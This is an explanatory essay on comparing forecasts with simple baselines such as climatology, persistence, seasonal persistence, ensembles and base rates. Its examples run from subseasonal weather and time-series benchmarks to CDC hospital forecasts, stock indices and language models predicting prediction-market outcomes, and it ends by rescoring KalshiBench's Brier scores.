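The indirect evidence is mixed. *The AI Weather Quest*, the launch article by Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2025), shows that the physics model's temperature skill is higher in the tropics, where warming stands out most from the usual variation. But slow changes in the ocean also make the weather more predictable there. ECMWF found strong skill during recent heatwaves outside the tropics, which fits either explanation. Against the warming explanation, Schloer and colleagues found that one of ECMWF's AI models had negative temperature scores mainly in the deep tropics, so a warmer climate evidently doesn't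 guarantee a positive score.

Adding a trend-adjusted climatology to the leaderboards would resolve this question with little effort. Until then, a physics model is the safer baseline for temperature, because its forecasts start from today's warmer air and oceans and so already include much of the warming.

### Physics models as the second baseline

A physics model uses equations for air, heat and moisture to calculate how the atmosphere will change. Forecasters run it many times from slightly different starting states, and the share of runs that end in a given range is the forecast probability for that range. Before the contest began, Talib and colleagues scored six national and international physics models on forecasts from July 2024 to June 2025. Only the ECMWF and Canadian models consistently beat climatology.

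Some of the other models lost to climatology partly because they had too few runs. If a model draws its runs at random from the true climate, its expected skill score is −1 divided by the number of runs, or −0.10 with 10 runs and −0.01 with 100. After a correction for this, the Korean and Japanese models also beat climatology on temperature and pressure, though most models still lost on rainfall. The reference data, which ECMWF produces by combining observations with its own physics model, may also favor models that resemble ECMWF's.

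For the 26 weeks of the first two periods, Talib and colleagues compared the best entrant of each type with ECMWF's physics model week by week. MicroEnsemble's model, MicroDuet, was significantly better on all three quantities at both lead times. The best purely data-driven model, which uses no live physics forecast, and the best hybrid, which combines physics forecasts with past observations, were clearly better only on rainfall. Talib and colleagues chose the best entrants using the same weeks, which makes their results look somewhat better than they should, but MicroDuet won both periods, so its lead is unlikely to be luck.

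The average of all six physics models is a tougher baseline because their separate errors partly cancel. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026), the MicroDuet team's own paper, reports that this average scored above climatology on autumn rainfall even though each of the six models scored below it. MicroDuet scored 0.06 to 0.07 on rainfall, about twice the six-model average's score at three weeks and three times its score at four weeks. In winter, MicroDuet was the only model among those of 37 teams to beat the six-model average on all three quantities.

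Schloer and colleagues report that ECMWF's own data-driven model nearly tied with the physics model over 29 weeks, from August 2025 to February 2026. The physics model did better on temperature, the two tied on pressure, and the AI model was significantly better on rainfall at three weeks. Averaged over the three quantities, the AI model was very slightly ahead. A closely related version uses about 200 times less energy per run than the physics model, though it has a coarser resolution. Equal skill for much less energy could be a good reason for a weather service to switch.

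### Why correcting the physics model won

MicroDuet starts with ECMWF's physics-based forecasts and removes their recurring errors. Like Finley's tornado forecasts, the physics-based forecasts can contain useful information and still score worse than a simple baseline because they are badly calibrated. For example, a model that always runs 2°C too warm puts far too many weeks in the warmest range.

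The correction has three main parts, according to Guan and colleagues.

- A neural network called PoET adjusts all of the physics model's runs together, after training on about 20 years of earlier forecasts and the weather that followed.
- A second method compares past probabilities with what happened at the same time of year. If the model gave the warmest range 30% on average and it occurred 20% of the time, the method subtracts 10 points.
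- A third method fits a weighted combination of the physics forecast, two recent observations and the 20-year climatology at each grid point. It is a relative of the blend of persistence and climatology that Murphy recommended.

Before the contest, the team used the parts' 2024 results to choose how to mix them for each quantity. The third method alone significantly beat ECMWF's standard corrected forecasts on past data for everything except pressure at four weeks. Much of the gain therefore came from a regression with four inputs, which can also pick up some recent warming. In 2025, the second and third methods together doubled the average score of ECMWF's data-driven model from about 0.03, so the approach doesn't require a physics model.

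The gain looks much larger against uncorrected physics forecasts than against corrected ones. In tests on 2024, the uncorrected forecasts scored −0.08 on temperature at three weeks and PoET scored 0.19. But weather centers already remove much of the bias by comparing each forecast with the model's own past forecasts instead of with past weather. That standard correction raised the temperature scores for 2016–2024 from below zero to 0.07–0.10. The team's second and third methods then raised them by a further 26–37%.

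### The rainfall gains

The standard correction makes the physics forecasts of rainfall worse. Guan and colleagues found that the uncorrected forecasts scored 0.023 over 2016–2024, while the corrected ones scored almost zero. An entrant that beats the corrected rainfall forecasts may therefore be beating a weak baseline.

The LP team, from the Jiangsu Climate Center in China, compared each ECMWF rainfall forecast with the model's own past forecasts and with past weather, then blended the resulting probabilities. The method needs no training. It took fewer than 100 lines of additional code and runs in under ten seconds on an ordinary computer, the team's Lu Peng said in an ECMWF news release (2026). LP finished second in winter at three weeks and third at four.

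| Winter skill score | LP, three weeks | ECMWF physics, three weeks | LP, four weeks | ECMWF physics, four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 | 0.036 |
| Pressure | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| Rainfall | 0.065 | 0.013 | 0.046 | −0.005 |

The team's slides describe the method as a new baseline, and it is worth using as one. A neural network that scores 0.05 on rainfall comfortably beats ECMWF's standard forecast, but it may have learned nothing beyond what this blend already captures. The positive rainfall scores of purely data-driven models still deserve some credit, because those models don't use the physics forecast. Schloer and colleagues add that some of their model's largest regional gains came in very dry places, where small amounts of rain can inflate a skill score.

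### A few days ahead, the rival changes

Climatology is hard to beat three weeks ahead because so little else is known about the weather that far out. A few days ahead, it is a very weak baseline that nearly any modern system beats. In an invented example, climatology's error is 1.00, and three days ahead a physics model's error is 0.05 and an AI model's is 0.04. The AI model's skill score against climatology is 0.96, barely above the physics model's 0.95, but its skill score against the physics model is 0.20. Three weeks ahead, the physics model's error might be 0.96 and the AI model's 0.94, so the AI model would score 0.06 against climatology and 0.02 against the physics model.

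At short range, the physics model is the baseline for distinguishing between good AI models. At three weeks, a researcher needs both the physics model and climatology as baselines, because a physics model can be worse than climatology, in which case beating it would prove little.

AI models are now competitive with physics models in the short-range comparison. In July 2026, Schloer and colleagues reported results for a version of ECMWF's AI model designed for daily operations. In the tropics, it was significantly better than the physics model during the first two weeks, both at the surface and in the lower atmosphere. In the Northern Hemisphere, it was slightly but significantly better at the surface in the first week and about equal on most other measures. This was a backtest on 2007–2011, and the model had trained on years both before and after that period, so it could have learned information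 about the climate trend that a live forecaster would not have had.

Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* that AI models rival physics models at these ranges. They also note that the leading AI models still train on weather records that physics models helped to produce, and usually get their starting conditions from physics models too. The AI models can do worse than physics models on record-breaking extremes, which by definition are missing from their training data. An average over ordinary weeks gives such events little weight, so a weather service that issues warnings should compare the two kinds of model separately on extremes.

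## Time-series models against the last observed value

Unlike weather models, which start from equations for air and heat, forecasts of a shop's sales or a hospital's admissions rely mostly on past values of the series. The forecasting methods range from arithmetic to large neural networks. The simple baselines are again the last value (persistence) and the value one cycle earlier (seasonal persistence).

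### Scaled error

Nobody can sensibly average errors in dollars, patients and megawatts. Percentage errors have no units, but they explode when the true value is close to zero. In 2006 the forecasting researchers Rob Hyndman and Anne Koehler proposed using persistence as the unit instead. Their measure is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE):

MASE = average absolute error of the forecast ÷ average absolute error of persistence on the training data

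For seasonal data, *Zeus* (2026), a paper on a pretrained forecasting model, gives the denominator as the average of |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ| over the training period. Here yₜ is the value at time t and m is the number of steps in a cycle, such as 4 for quarterly data. When m is 1, the denominator is the average error of plain persistence, which predicts that each value will equal the one before it.

Suppose a shop has two years of quarterly sales and a model forecasts the third.

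| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| Year 2 | 22 | 33 | 54 | 43 |
| Model's forecast for year 3 | 24 | 36 | 57 | 45 |
| Actual sales in year 3 | 26 | 37 | 60 | 47 |

Between the first two years, sales changed by 2, 3, 4 and 3, an average of 3. The model's errors average 2, so its MASE is 2/3, or 0.67. Seasonal persistence, which repeats year 2, misses by 4.5 on average, so its MASE is 1.5. On new data, a model's MASE should therefore be compared with that of persistence rather than with 1. In a calmer year, persistence might score 0.8 and beat a model that scores 0.9.

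Benchmarks solve this by dividing the model's MASE by the MASE of seasonal persistence on the same test. *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026) does this on two of the main benchmarks. The shop's model has a relative error of 0.67 ÷ 1.5 = 0.44, where 1 is a tie with seasonal persistence and lower is better. Plain persistence repeats the winter figure of 43 all year and scores 2.44. A clerk who adds last year's average growth of 3 to each of last year's figures scores 0.33, which beats the model.

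Seasonal persistence is a fairly weak rival even without growth, because it copies last year's accidents. Suppose each December's sales are a fixed level plus independent noise with variance σ². Seasonal persistence then has an expected squared error of 2σ², as persistence does on any uncorrelated series. A forecaster who averages the last K Decembers has an expected squared error of σ²(1 + 1/K). If the noise follows a bell curve, the relative error is the square root of the ratio:

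Relative error = √((1 + 1/K) ÷ 2)

The score is 0.77 with five Decembers and approaches 0.71 as the number of Decembers grows. A neural network that scores 0.75 on such data may have learned only to take an average.

### Simple methods against machine learning

Spyros Makridakis has organized the M competitions, a series of forecasting contests, since 1982. The fourth, M4, in 2018, used 100,000 time series from business, economics and other fields. One of its baselines removes the seasonal pattern from a series, repeats the last adjusted value and puts the pattern back. Only one of six pure machine-learning entries beat this baseline. None beat a plain average of three exponential smoothing methods, which forecast from past values and give recent ones more weight. The winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined exponential smoothing with a neural network and was nearly 10% more accurate than that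 average.

Learning methods did much better in the M5 competition, held in 2020 on Walmart sales data. The winning entry used decision trees and had an error about 22% lower than the best simple baseline. Entrants could learn from thousands of related products, and they had prices and a calendar of events. Yet fewer than one team in ten beat the best simple baseline, and just over a third beat seasonal persistence.

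Researchers have adapted the transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to forecast time series hundreds of steps ahead. In *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (2023), Zeng, Chen and colleagues compared these transformers with a one-layer linear model, which predicts each future value as a weighted sum of past ones. The linear model matched or beat the transformers on nine standard datasets. On exchange rates, repeating the last value gave an error about 45% lower than that of the transformers. Newer transformers, which read a series in short blocks instead of point by point, soon outperformed the linear models on the same tests.

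Other researchers put an existing language model inside a forecaster, hoping that what it had learned from text would help predict numbers. In 2024 Tan, Merrill and colleagues took three such systems and either removed the language model or replaced it with a single small layer. Accuracy stayed the same or improved in most comparisons, and training took far less time. This is evidence against building text models into forecasters, but it doesn't show whether a large model trained on time series would help.

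### Pretrained models on recent benchmarks

Developers have since built such models by training a network on a very large collection of real and simulated series. A user can then apply the network to a new series without further training. Chronos-2 from Amazon and TimesFM 3.0 from Google are two of the strongest models. *TabPFN-3* (2026) gives results for Chronos-2 and its own model on fev-bench, a set of 100 forecasting tasks.

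| Method | Error relative to seasonal persistence | Head-to-head comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.65 | 87% |
| TabPFN-TS-3 | 0.69 | 70% |
| Statistical ensemble | 0.80 | 44% |
| Seasonal persistence | 1.00 | 20% |

The ensemble in the third row appears to average standard statistical methods such as exponential smoothing. It is a better baseline than seasonal persistence because it averages out noise and follows trends. Chronos-2's error is 35% below that of seasonal persistence but only about 19% below the ensemble's. The ensemble failed on 11 of the tasks, which may have hurt its score slightly. Even so, a 19% reduction is substantial, and M4's conclusion no longer holds for the best models. Chronos-2 is also faster, with a listed running time of 0.8 seconds against the ensemble's 149, because it doesn't have to be fitted to each series.

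Results on another benchmark, GIFT-Eval, are similar. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) divides the benchmark's short-range tasks into eight groups, and every pretrained model beat seasonal persistence in all of them. TimesFM 3.0's error was between 0.51 and 0.70 times that of seasonal persistence. But plain persistence also beat seasonal persistence in three of the groups. In one of these, plain persistence had a relative error of 0.87 and TimesFM 3.0 had 0.60, so TimesFM 3.0's error was 0.69 times that of plain persistence.

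A pretrained model may have been trained on a benchmark's series. The TIME benchmark reduces this risk with 50 new datasets from 2020 to 2025. *t0* (2026) reports a relative error of 0.665 for its own model over the 98 TIME tasks, which placed it sixth. That is close to the leading scores on fev-bench, so memorized data probably doesn't explain most of the advantage. The models did best on series with strong trends or seasonal patterns. Part of the gain on trending series arises because the baseline always lags a full cycle behind, as in the shop example.

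A program made of simple parts can also forecast well. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system called Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). A language model rewrites a program, the system scores each version, and a search procedure selects which versions to develop further. For the GIFT-Eval benchmark, ERA wrote a forecaster that estimates the level, trend, season and calendar effects in turn, subtracting each one before estimating the next. It was highly competitive on the May 2025 leaderboard, which included pretrained networks. But ERA searched for a high average score on GIFT-Eval itself, so the program may do less well on other series.

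The pretrained models' success has exceptions. *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025) tested models on four logs of events in organizations, including hospital billing. Most pretrained models clearly beat seasonal persistence, but some smaller, older ones did not on one log. XGBoost, a popular method that learned from each log separately, did worse than seasonal persistence on most of them. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), a benchmark that keeps adding new data, lists Chronos-2, TiRex and TimesFM 2.5 with larger errors than seasonal persistence on one of ten series. Three other models' errors on that series are more than 20 times smaller, which suggests that the entries don't all cover the same dates.

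### Industrial data

Sensor readings from factories and wells come every few seconds and often have no fixed cycle. *IND-Eval* (Haugland, Gulin and colleagues, 2026) tested three pretrained models on 187 tasks from nine industrial sources. The baseline repeated the last reading for sources with no regular cycle and used seasonal persistence for the rest. The table gives errors relative to these baselines.

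| Source | TimesFM 3.0 | Chronos-2 | TiRex-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore drilling | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Solar plants (simulated) | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Microgrid | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Electricity transformers | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Oil wells | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Tablet manufacturing | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Electricity meters | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Laboratory flow of air and water | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
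| Metro-train compressor | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| All sources, equally weighted | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The improvement over repeating the last reading depends more on the data source than on the choice of model. A model would cut the error by 8–10% for a drilling company and by about 60% for a metro operator. The large differences between models on the flow data are based on only six recorded events.

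Haugland and colleagues' data selection may have increased some of these margins. They dropped metro-train recordings that had gone dead and oil-well windows in which every sensor barely moved, judging both by the period to be forecast. Repeating the last reading is nearly perfect when nothing moves, so an engineer who needs forecasts around the clock should expect a smaller advantage than the table shows. A compressor also switches on and off, which makes its latest reading a poor guide to the next half hour. A statistical model would be harder to beat, but the comparison includes only the two kinds of persistence.

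For electricity meters, plain persistence has about twice the error of seasonal persistence, because demand at midnight is a poor predictor of demand at noon. TimesFM 3.0's relative error of 0.70 against seasonal persistence would fall to 0.34 against plain persistence.

Haugland and colleagues also trained small models entirely on simulated series. A model trained with a general simulator beat seasonal persistence on 43 of 54 GIFT-Eval tasks. When they changed the simulator to imitate the oscillations of certain oil wells, the new model did better on those wells but beat seasonal persistence on only 21 of the 54 tasks, and its average error across them was 14% higher than that of seasonal persistence. A model trained on an equal mixture of the two kinds of simulated series had the best results on the wells and beat seasonal persistence on 42 tasks.

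### Forecasting the S&P 500

Stock prices are a much harder case, because traders act on any predictable change until little of it remains. Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, forecast the next day's closing level of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. They trained models on data from 2006 to 2021 and tested them on 966 trading days from September 2021 to July 2025. The inputs were the latest close and eight other series, including interest rates, unemployment and measures of recent price movement.

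The best model had a root-mean-square error of 54 points, around 1% of an index that was mostly between about 4,500 and 6,000, and its forecasts had a 0.997 correlation with outcomes. Persistence, which uses today's close as the forecast for tomorrow, had an error of 53 points and the same correlation. Its error is the size of a typical daily move, which is small relative to the index, so any forecast that stays near the latest close will look accurate.

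| Best version of each type | Error in index points | Skill score against persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 53.16 | 0 |
| Three-layer recurrent network | 53.97 | −0.03 |
| One-layer LSTM | 54.06 | −0.03 |
| Multi-layer LSTM | 54.41 | −0.05 |
| Linear regression (lasso) | 54.63 | −0.06 |
| One-layer recurrent network | 56.27 | −0.12 |

A recurrent network reads a series step by step and keeps a running memory, and an LSTM is a type of recurrent network that retains information for longer. Sitaula and Opitz tested five kinds of linear regression and 24 network designs, training each network design 30 times. None had a lower average error than persistence, which uses the last observed value as the forecast, even though they picked the representative of each model type by its results on the test period, which favors the models.

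Earlier papers reported errors of 30 to 40 points on this task. Sitaula and Opitz blame three habits. Some researchers smooth the prices and then measure the error against the smoothed series, which can remove 10 to 20 points. Many leave out persistence, so readers can't tell whether an error is large or small. Others train a model many times and report only the best run, which can remove another 1 to 3 points. One of the 180 runs of the one-layer recurrent network reached 52.99, just below persistence, and would have looked like a success if reported alone. Together, the three habits could turn an error of 55 points into a reported 34. The 34 is an estimate, because Sitaula and Opitz's own results use only unsmoothed prices.

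Sitaula and Opitz then averaged ten networks of each of the two best designs, which brought the errors down to 53.71 and 53.90. Neither differed significantly from persistence. By their figures, a model would have needed to cut the squared error by about 4% for the difference to be significant over 966 days. The test therefore rules out the large gains reported in the older literature, but it could miss a very small one, and it doesn't show whether a small gain would earn money after trading costs. They tested no transformers or pretrained models, but these would face the same difficulty, because the past values of an index that moves almost at random are little help in predicting its future ones.

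### COVID-19 hospital admissions

Epidemics are more predictable than share prices because infections lead to more infections. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects forecasts from many teams in public hubs. According to CDC's *Behind the Model*, the agency began its influenza challenge in 2013 and has supported the COVID-19 Forecast Hub since March 2020. Each week, teams forecast hospital admissions in every state for the current week and the next three.

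The hub's baseline uses the most recent observed value as its central forecast for all four weeks and sets the range around it from the size of past changes. Forecasts are usually scored with the weighted interval score, which adds the width of a forecast's ranges to a penalty when the outcome falls outside them. Lower scores are better, and for a forecast of a single number the score equals the absolute error.

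The stronger baseline is the hub's ensemble, which is the median of the teams' forecasts. nfidd's *Evaluating real-world outbreak forecasts*, part of a course on infectious-disease modeling, scores both baselines over 33 weeks of live forecasts from November 2024 to July 2025.

| | Ensemble | Flat line |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the ranges | 20.2 | 20.8 |
| Penalty for forecasting too low | 14.2 | 27.0 |
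| Penalty for forecasting too high | 6.8 | 11.8 |
| Weighted interval score | 41.2 | 59.7 |

The ensemble's score was 31% lower. Its ranges were about as wide as the flat line's, so nearly all of the gain came from placing them more accurately, especially when admissions were higher than the flat line predicted. A seasonal average for COVID-19, built from the same time of year since 2022, scored 130 over 32 of the weeks and was a far worse guide than last week's admissions.

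Teams that skip weeks or places can't be ranked alongside teams that forecast all of them. The best raw score in the course's data, 7.6, came from a CDC model that submitted forecasts in only 11 weeks and for two of the four time horizons. The forecasting site Metaculus has the worst, 1,315, because it forecast a single location, evidently the whole country, where the numbers are far larger than in any state.

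The ensemble is hard to beat consistently. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that no single type of model was best every season, but the ensemble ranked near the top. A single model can still win a season. In the *season summary 2025* from Delphi, a group at Carnegie Mellon University, the best influenza model scored 128.6 against the ensemble's 140.8 (lower is better), though nobody could have been sure in advance which of the many models would do best.

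In September 2025, Google claimed to have beaten the COVID-19 ensemble with programs written by ERA. For each forecasting period of the 2024–25 season, ERA wrote models and chose one based on its results over the preceding six weeks. Aygün and colleagues report an average score of 26, against 29 for the ensemble. They also report that 14 ERA-written models beat the ensemble, though that comparison covers only three forecast dates. Many of the successful models combined a seasonal average with a method that extends recent values, much like the blend Murphy recommended to meteorologists.

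The retrospective test used data as they stood on May 1, 2025. Hospitals often report late. If a state had counted 80 admissions by the day of a forecast and late reports then raised the figure to 120, the ensemble's teams would have had to start from 80, but ERA's model could have started from 120.

In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) sorted Google's forecasts by how much the last available figure later changed. Where it changed by more than a quarter, Google's score was 31% better than the ensemble's. Where it changed by 1% or less, the two scored equally well. The forecasts of December 28, 2024, when holiday reporting was poor, account for 28% of the difference. Bracher and Funk conclude that virtually all of the reported 11% gain came from the revised data. Rerunning the models on the original figures would test this more directly,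 but there is no obvious reason a better model would lose its advantage where the data were sound. Matching the ensemble would still be a good result for machine-written programs.

Google then submitted live forecasts every week during the 2025–26 season for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists Google's model among the contributors. Google now combined many ERA-written models instead of choosing one. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that this combination consistently matched or outperformed the CDC ensembles. *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* (Dorfman and Brenner, 2026) reports that by late May it had the best average for the season on all three diseases.

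The scoring was not fully independent of Google. Nicholas Reich, who runs the public leaderboards for influenza and COVID-19, consults on the project, as Google Research (2026) discloses, and co-wrote the paper on the live forecasts. But nobody could revise the forecasts after submitting them, and Bracher and Funk, who had rejected the earlier claim, call the live performance convincing. They also warn that rankings can change markedly from one season to the next. Luck is a less likely explanation because Google's forecasts led on three diseases at once, although all three results come from the same winter.

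## Language models without search against the base rate

A forecast of hospital admissions can repeat last week's figure, but a question such as "Will the government fall by June?" has no earlier value to repeat, so the simple baseline is the base rate instead of persistence. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, and Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, compared language models with the base rate on resolved prediction-market questions. The models could not search the web or see the market price, so they had to rely on the wording of each question and what they had learned in training. Li and colleagues found a modest gain over the base rate. Nel reported that four of five models did worse than the base rate, but much of that result seems to come from a misunderstanding about what the models' percentages meant.

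### Why "no" is usually the right answer

Most questions on prediction markets resolve "no". Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) found in *Hindcast* that 83% of 3,427 markets that had resolved to "yes" or "no" on the site Polymarket had ended in "no". Polymarket's accuracy page, which covers all its resolved markets, put the share at 73.3%, according to Protos' *This bot only bets ‘No’ on Polymarket*.

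One reason many questions resolve "no" is that a single event often has many markets. If a site opens a separate yes-or-no market on each of ten songs that might top the chart, at least nine must resolve "no". Another reason is that institutions are slow to act. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that when a large institution announces a plan, questions on whether it will happen within three months almost always resolve "no".

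The "always no" rule gives every event a 0% chance, so its Brier score equals the share of questions that resolve "yes". The base rate scores lower.

| Set of questions | Resolved "yes" | Brier score of "always no" | Brier score of the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, counted by Ye and colleagues | 17% | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Polymarket, all resolved markets | 27% | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Li and colleagues' later questions | about 32% | 0.32 | 0.22 |
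| Nel's questions | 40% | 0.40 | 0.24 |

"Always no" is a strong baseline on the percentage of correct answers, but a weak one on the Brier score. If more than a quarter of the questions resolve "yes", its Brier score is worse than that of answering 50% to every question.

Always betting "no" is also a poor way to make money. Protos describes a trading program by Sterling Crispin, an artist and former Apple researcher, that only bought "no" on Polymarket and lost money. If a contract pays $1 and wins 73.3% of the time, it is worth 73.3 cents on average, so a trader who pays 75 cents for it loses an average of 1.7 cents per contract, even though most of the bets win.

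### Six models on 3,000 Polymarket questions

Li and colleagues drew 3,000 questions from more than 600,000 resolved Polymarket markets, across nine subject areas. Half had resolved by the end of 2024 and half after June 2025. The later half is the better test because the models' training data mostly ended before those events. Each model saw only the question and gave a probability. The table shows the results for the later half, with the skill score calculated from the two Brier scores.

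| Model | Brier score | Brier score of the base rate | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.216 | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.216 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.217 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.216 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.216 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | 0.216 | −0.08 |

The four Claude models, made by Anthropic, had 11–15% less error than the base rate. With more than 1,000 questions, those gains are too large to be sampling luck. The larger of the two Qwen models, which Alibaba released in 2024, roughly tied with the base rate, and the smaller one did worse.

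Li and colleagues say that the Claude models "barely" beat the base rate. That may be too harsh, since nobody knows how much of the remaining error a forecaster could have removed. Li and colleagues did not compare the models with the market price, which is usually much harder to beat. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji found in *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) that the best of four open models without search had a 25% higher Brier score than the market, crowd or statistical forecast already available.

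The baseline had a small advantage because Li and colleagues calculated it from the same questions they used for the test. A forecaster in June 2025 could not have known that about 32% of the later questions would resolve "yes". The share in the earlier half was about 37%, judging by the variance that Li and colleagues report. A forecaster who gave 37% for every later question would have scored about 0.219 instead of the baseline's 0.216, which would raise the best Claude model's skill score from 0.15 to 0.16.

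A more serious problem is that the baseline used one pooled rate for every subject. Li and colleagues did not test a separate rate for each category. A baseline with separate rates would match the best Claude model if the categories' "yes" rates had a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points around the overall rate.

The same gap makes the scores by category hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.126 on weather questions and 0.195 on sports. The better weather score could reflect skill or easier questions, and a reader can't tell which without the "yes" rate in each category. For example, if only 15% of the weather markets resolved "yes", always saying 15% would have scored 0.128.

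Remembering the outcomes probably explains little of the Claude models' gain. Sonnet 4.6 had the best opportunity to remember, because about 480 of its later questions had resolved before its training data ended, yet it did no better than Sonnet 4.5. The models also scored no better on the earlier half of the questions, with Brier scores of 0.196 to 0.220, even though all of those outcomes were old enough to be in their training data.

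An Opus model had a discrimination score of 0.034 and a calibration score of 0.012 on the later questions, for a net gain of 0.022 over the base rate. Perfect calibration would have raised its skill score from about 0.10 to 0.16. Most of the remaining error came from failing to separate events that happened from those that did not.

Li and colleagues also found no benefit from newer or more expensive Claude models. Opus 4.6 was worse than Opus 4.1 by a small but significant 0.009. This is weak evidence about progress in general, because the four models came out within months of one another, Anthropic has since replaced them, and without search, a model cannot benefit from being better at finding and weighing recent news. The models' errors also had an average correlation of 0.75 across questions, so all four beating the base rate is much weaker evidence than four independent successes would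 be.

Small open models without search also often fail to beat an easier baseline. Ye and colleagues chose 216 Polymarket questions with almost equal numbers of "yes" and "no" outcomes, where the base rate and a constant 50% both get a Brier score of 0.25. Only three of nine models did better. The best, Google's Gemma 3 27B, scored 0.214, and the worst scored 0.375.

### KalshiBench

Nel's test, KalshiBench, contains 300 questions from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange. The questions resolved in October and November 2025, after the stated training cutoffs of all five models. Each model received the question and the rules for resolving it, then answered "yes" or "no" and gave a number from 0 to 100. Always stating the base rate of 40% scores 0.241.

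| Model | Correct answers | Reported Brier score | Reported skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 0.227 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 0.339 | −0.41 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 0.346 | −0.44 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 0.347 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 0.433 | −0.80 |

These scores are surprisingly bad. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered nearly two-thirds of the questions correctly, yet its Brier score was far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% on every question would have received. Nel concludes that the models are badly overconfident and that extended reasoning makes this worse.

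Another possible explanation is the wording of the instructions. They define the figure as the model's confidence "that the answer is 'yes'", but the model has to give it immediately after its own answer. The instructions also state that a model which is 70% confident should be correct about 70% of the time. A model could easily give its confidence in whatever it had just answered instead. If it answers "no" and writes 96, the figure may be a 96% chance of "no". If the event then doesn't happen, the squared error should be 0.04², or about 0.002. If the figure is scored as a 96% chance of "yes", the squared error is 0.92.

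GPT-5.2's replies fit this explanation almost perfectly. It answered "yes" 69 times and "no" 231 times, but only one of its 300 figures was below 50%. So at least 230 of its "no" answers came with a figure of 50% or higher, which makes no sense if the figure was the chance of "yes".

Nel's tables also show that the scoring treated each figure as the chance of "yes". The tables group each model's figures into ranges and give an "accuracy" for each range. For GPT-5.2, those accuracies work out to 18, 24, 20, 24 and 35 questions in the five ranges above 50%, and none below. They add up to 121, the number of questions that resolved "yes", but GPT-5.2 answered 196 questions correctly. The "accuracy" is therefore the share of events that happened. This explains why, for figures above 90%, Nel reports GPT-5.2 as wrong 27.7% of the time in one table and right only 33.7% of the time in another.

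Nel does not mention this problem, and the explanation is an inference from the published counts. But those counts also allow a rough rescoring, in which each figure expresses confidence in the model's own answer. GPT-5.2's 104 wrong answers had an average confidence of 77%, and its 196 correct answers about 82%. If every answer had exactly its group's average confidence, the Brier score would be:

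(104 × 0.77² + 196 × 0.18²) ÷ 300 ≈ 0.23

The spread of individual figures around those averages adds about 0.02, which brings the score to 0.25. That is slightly worse than the base rate's 0.241 but much better than the reported 0.433.

The other models seem to have mixed the two meanings. In the next table, the third column gives the fewest "no" answers that could have come with a figure of 50% or higher. The fourth column uses the model's answer as given and treats the figure's distance from 50% as the model's confidence in it.

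| Model | "No" answers | With a figure of 50% or higher | Estimated skill score after rescoring | Skill score of the yes-or-no answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | at least 14 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | at least 161 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | at least 141 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | at least 230 | −0.03 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | at least 108 | −0.09 | 0.06 |

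The last column leaves out the disputed figures and, as with Finley's tornado forecasts, replaces each "yes" or "no" with how often the event happened after that answer. For GPT-5.2, events happened 62% of the time after "yes" and 34% after "no". Scored this way, all five models' answers beat the base rate, though the column slightly overstates their skill because the percentages come from the same 300 questions being scored.

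All five models were also right more often than "always no", at 64–69% of the time against 60%. GPT-5.2 differed from that rule only on its 69 "yes" answers, of which 43 were right and 26 wrong. Its lead of 17 correct answers is about twice the standard error, so the lead is probably real, but the true lead could be much smaller.

KalshiBench therefore provides little support for the claim that four of the five models forecast worse than the base rate. It also can't show that extended reasoning harms calibration, because GPT-5.2, which has the worst reported calibration, was also the most consistent in stating confidence in its own answer. But some of the overconfidence is real, since GPT-5.2's average confidence was 80% and it was right 65% of the time. The rescored values are estimates from published averages, and only the individual replies could show whether each stated confidence referred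 to the model's own answer or to "yes". Asking for a single probability of "yes", as Li and colleagues did, avoids most of this ambiguity.

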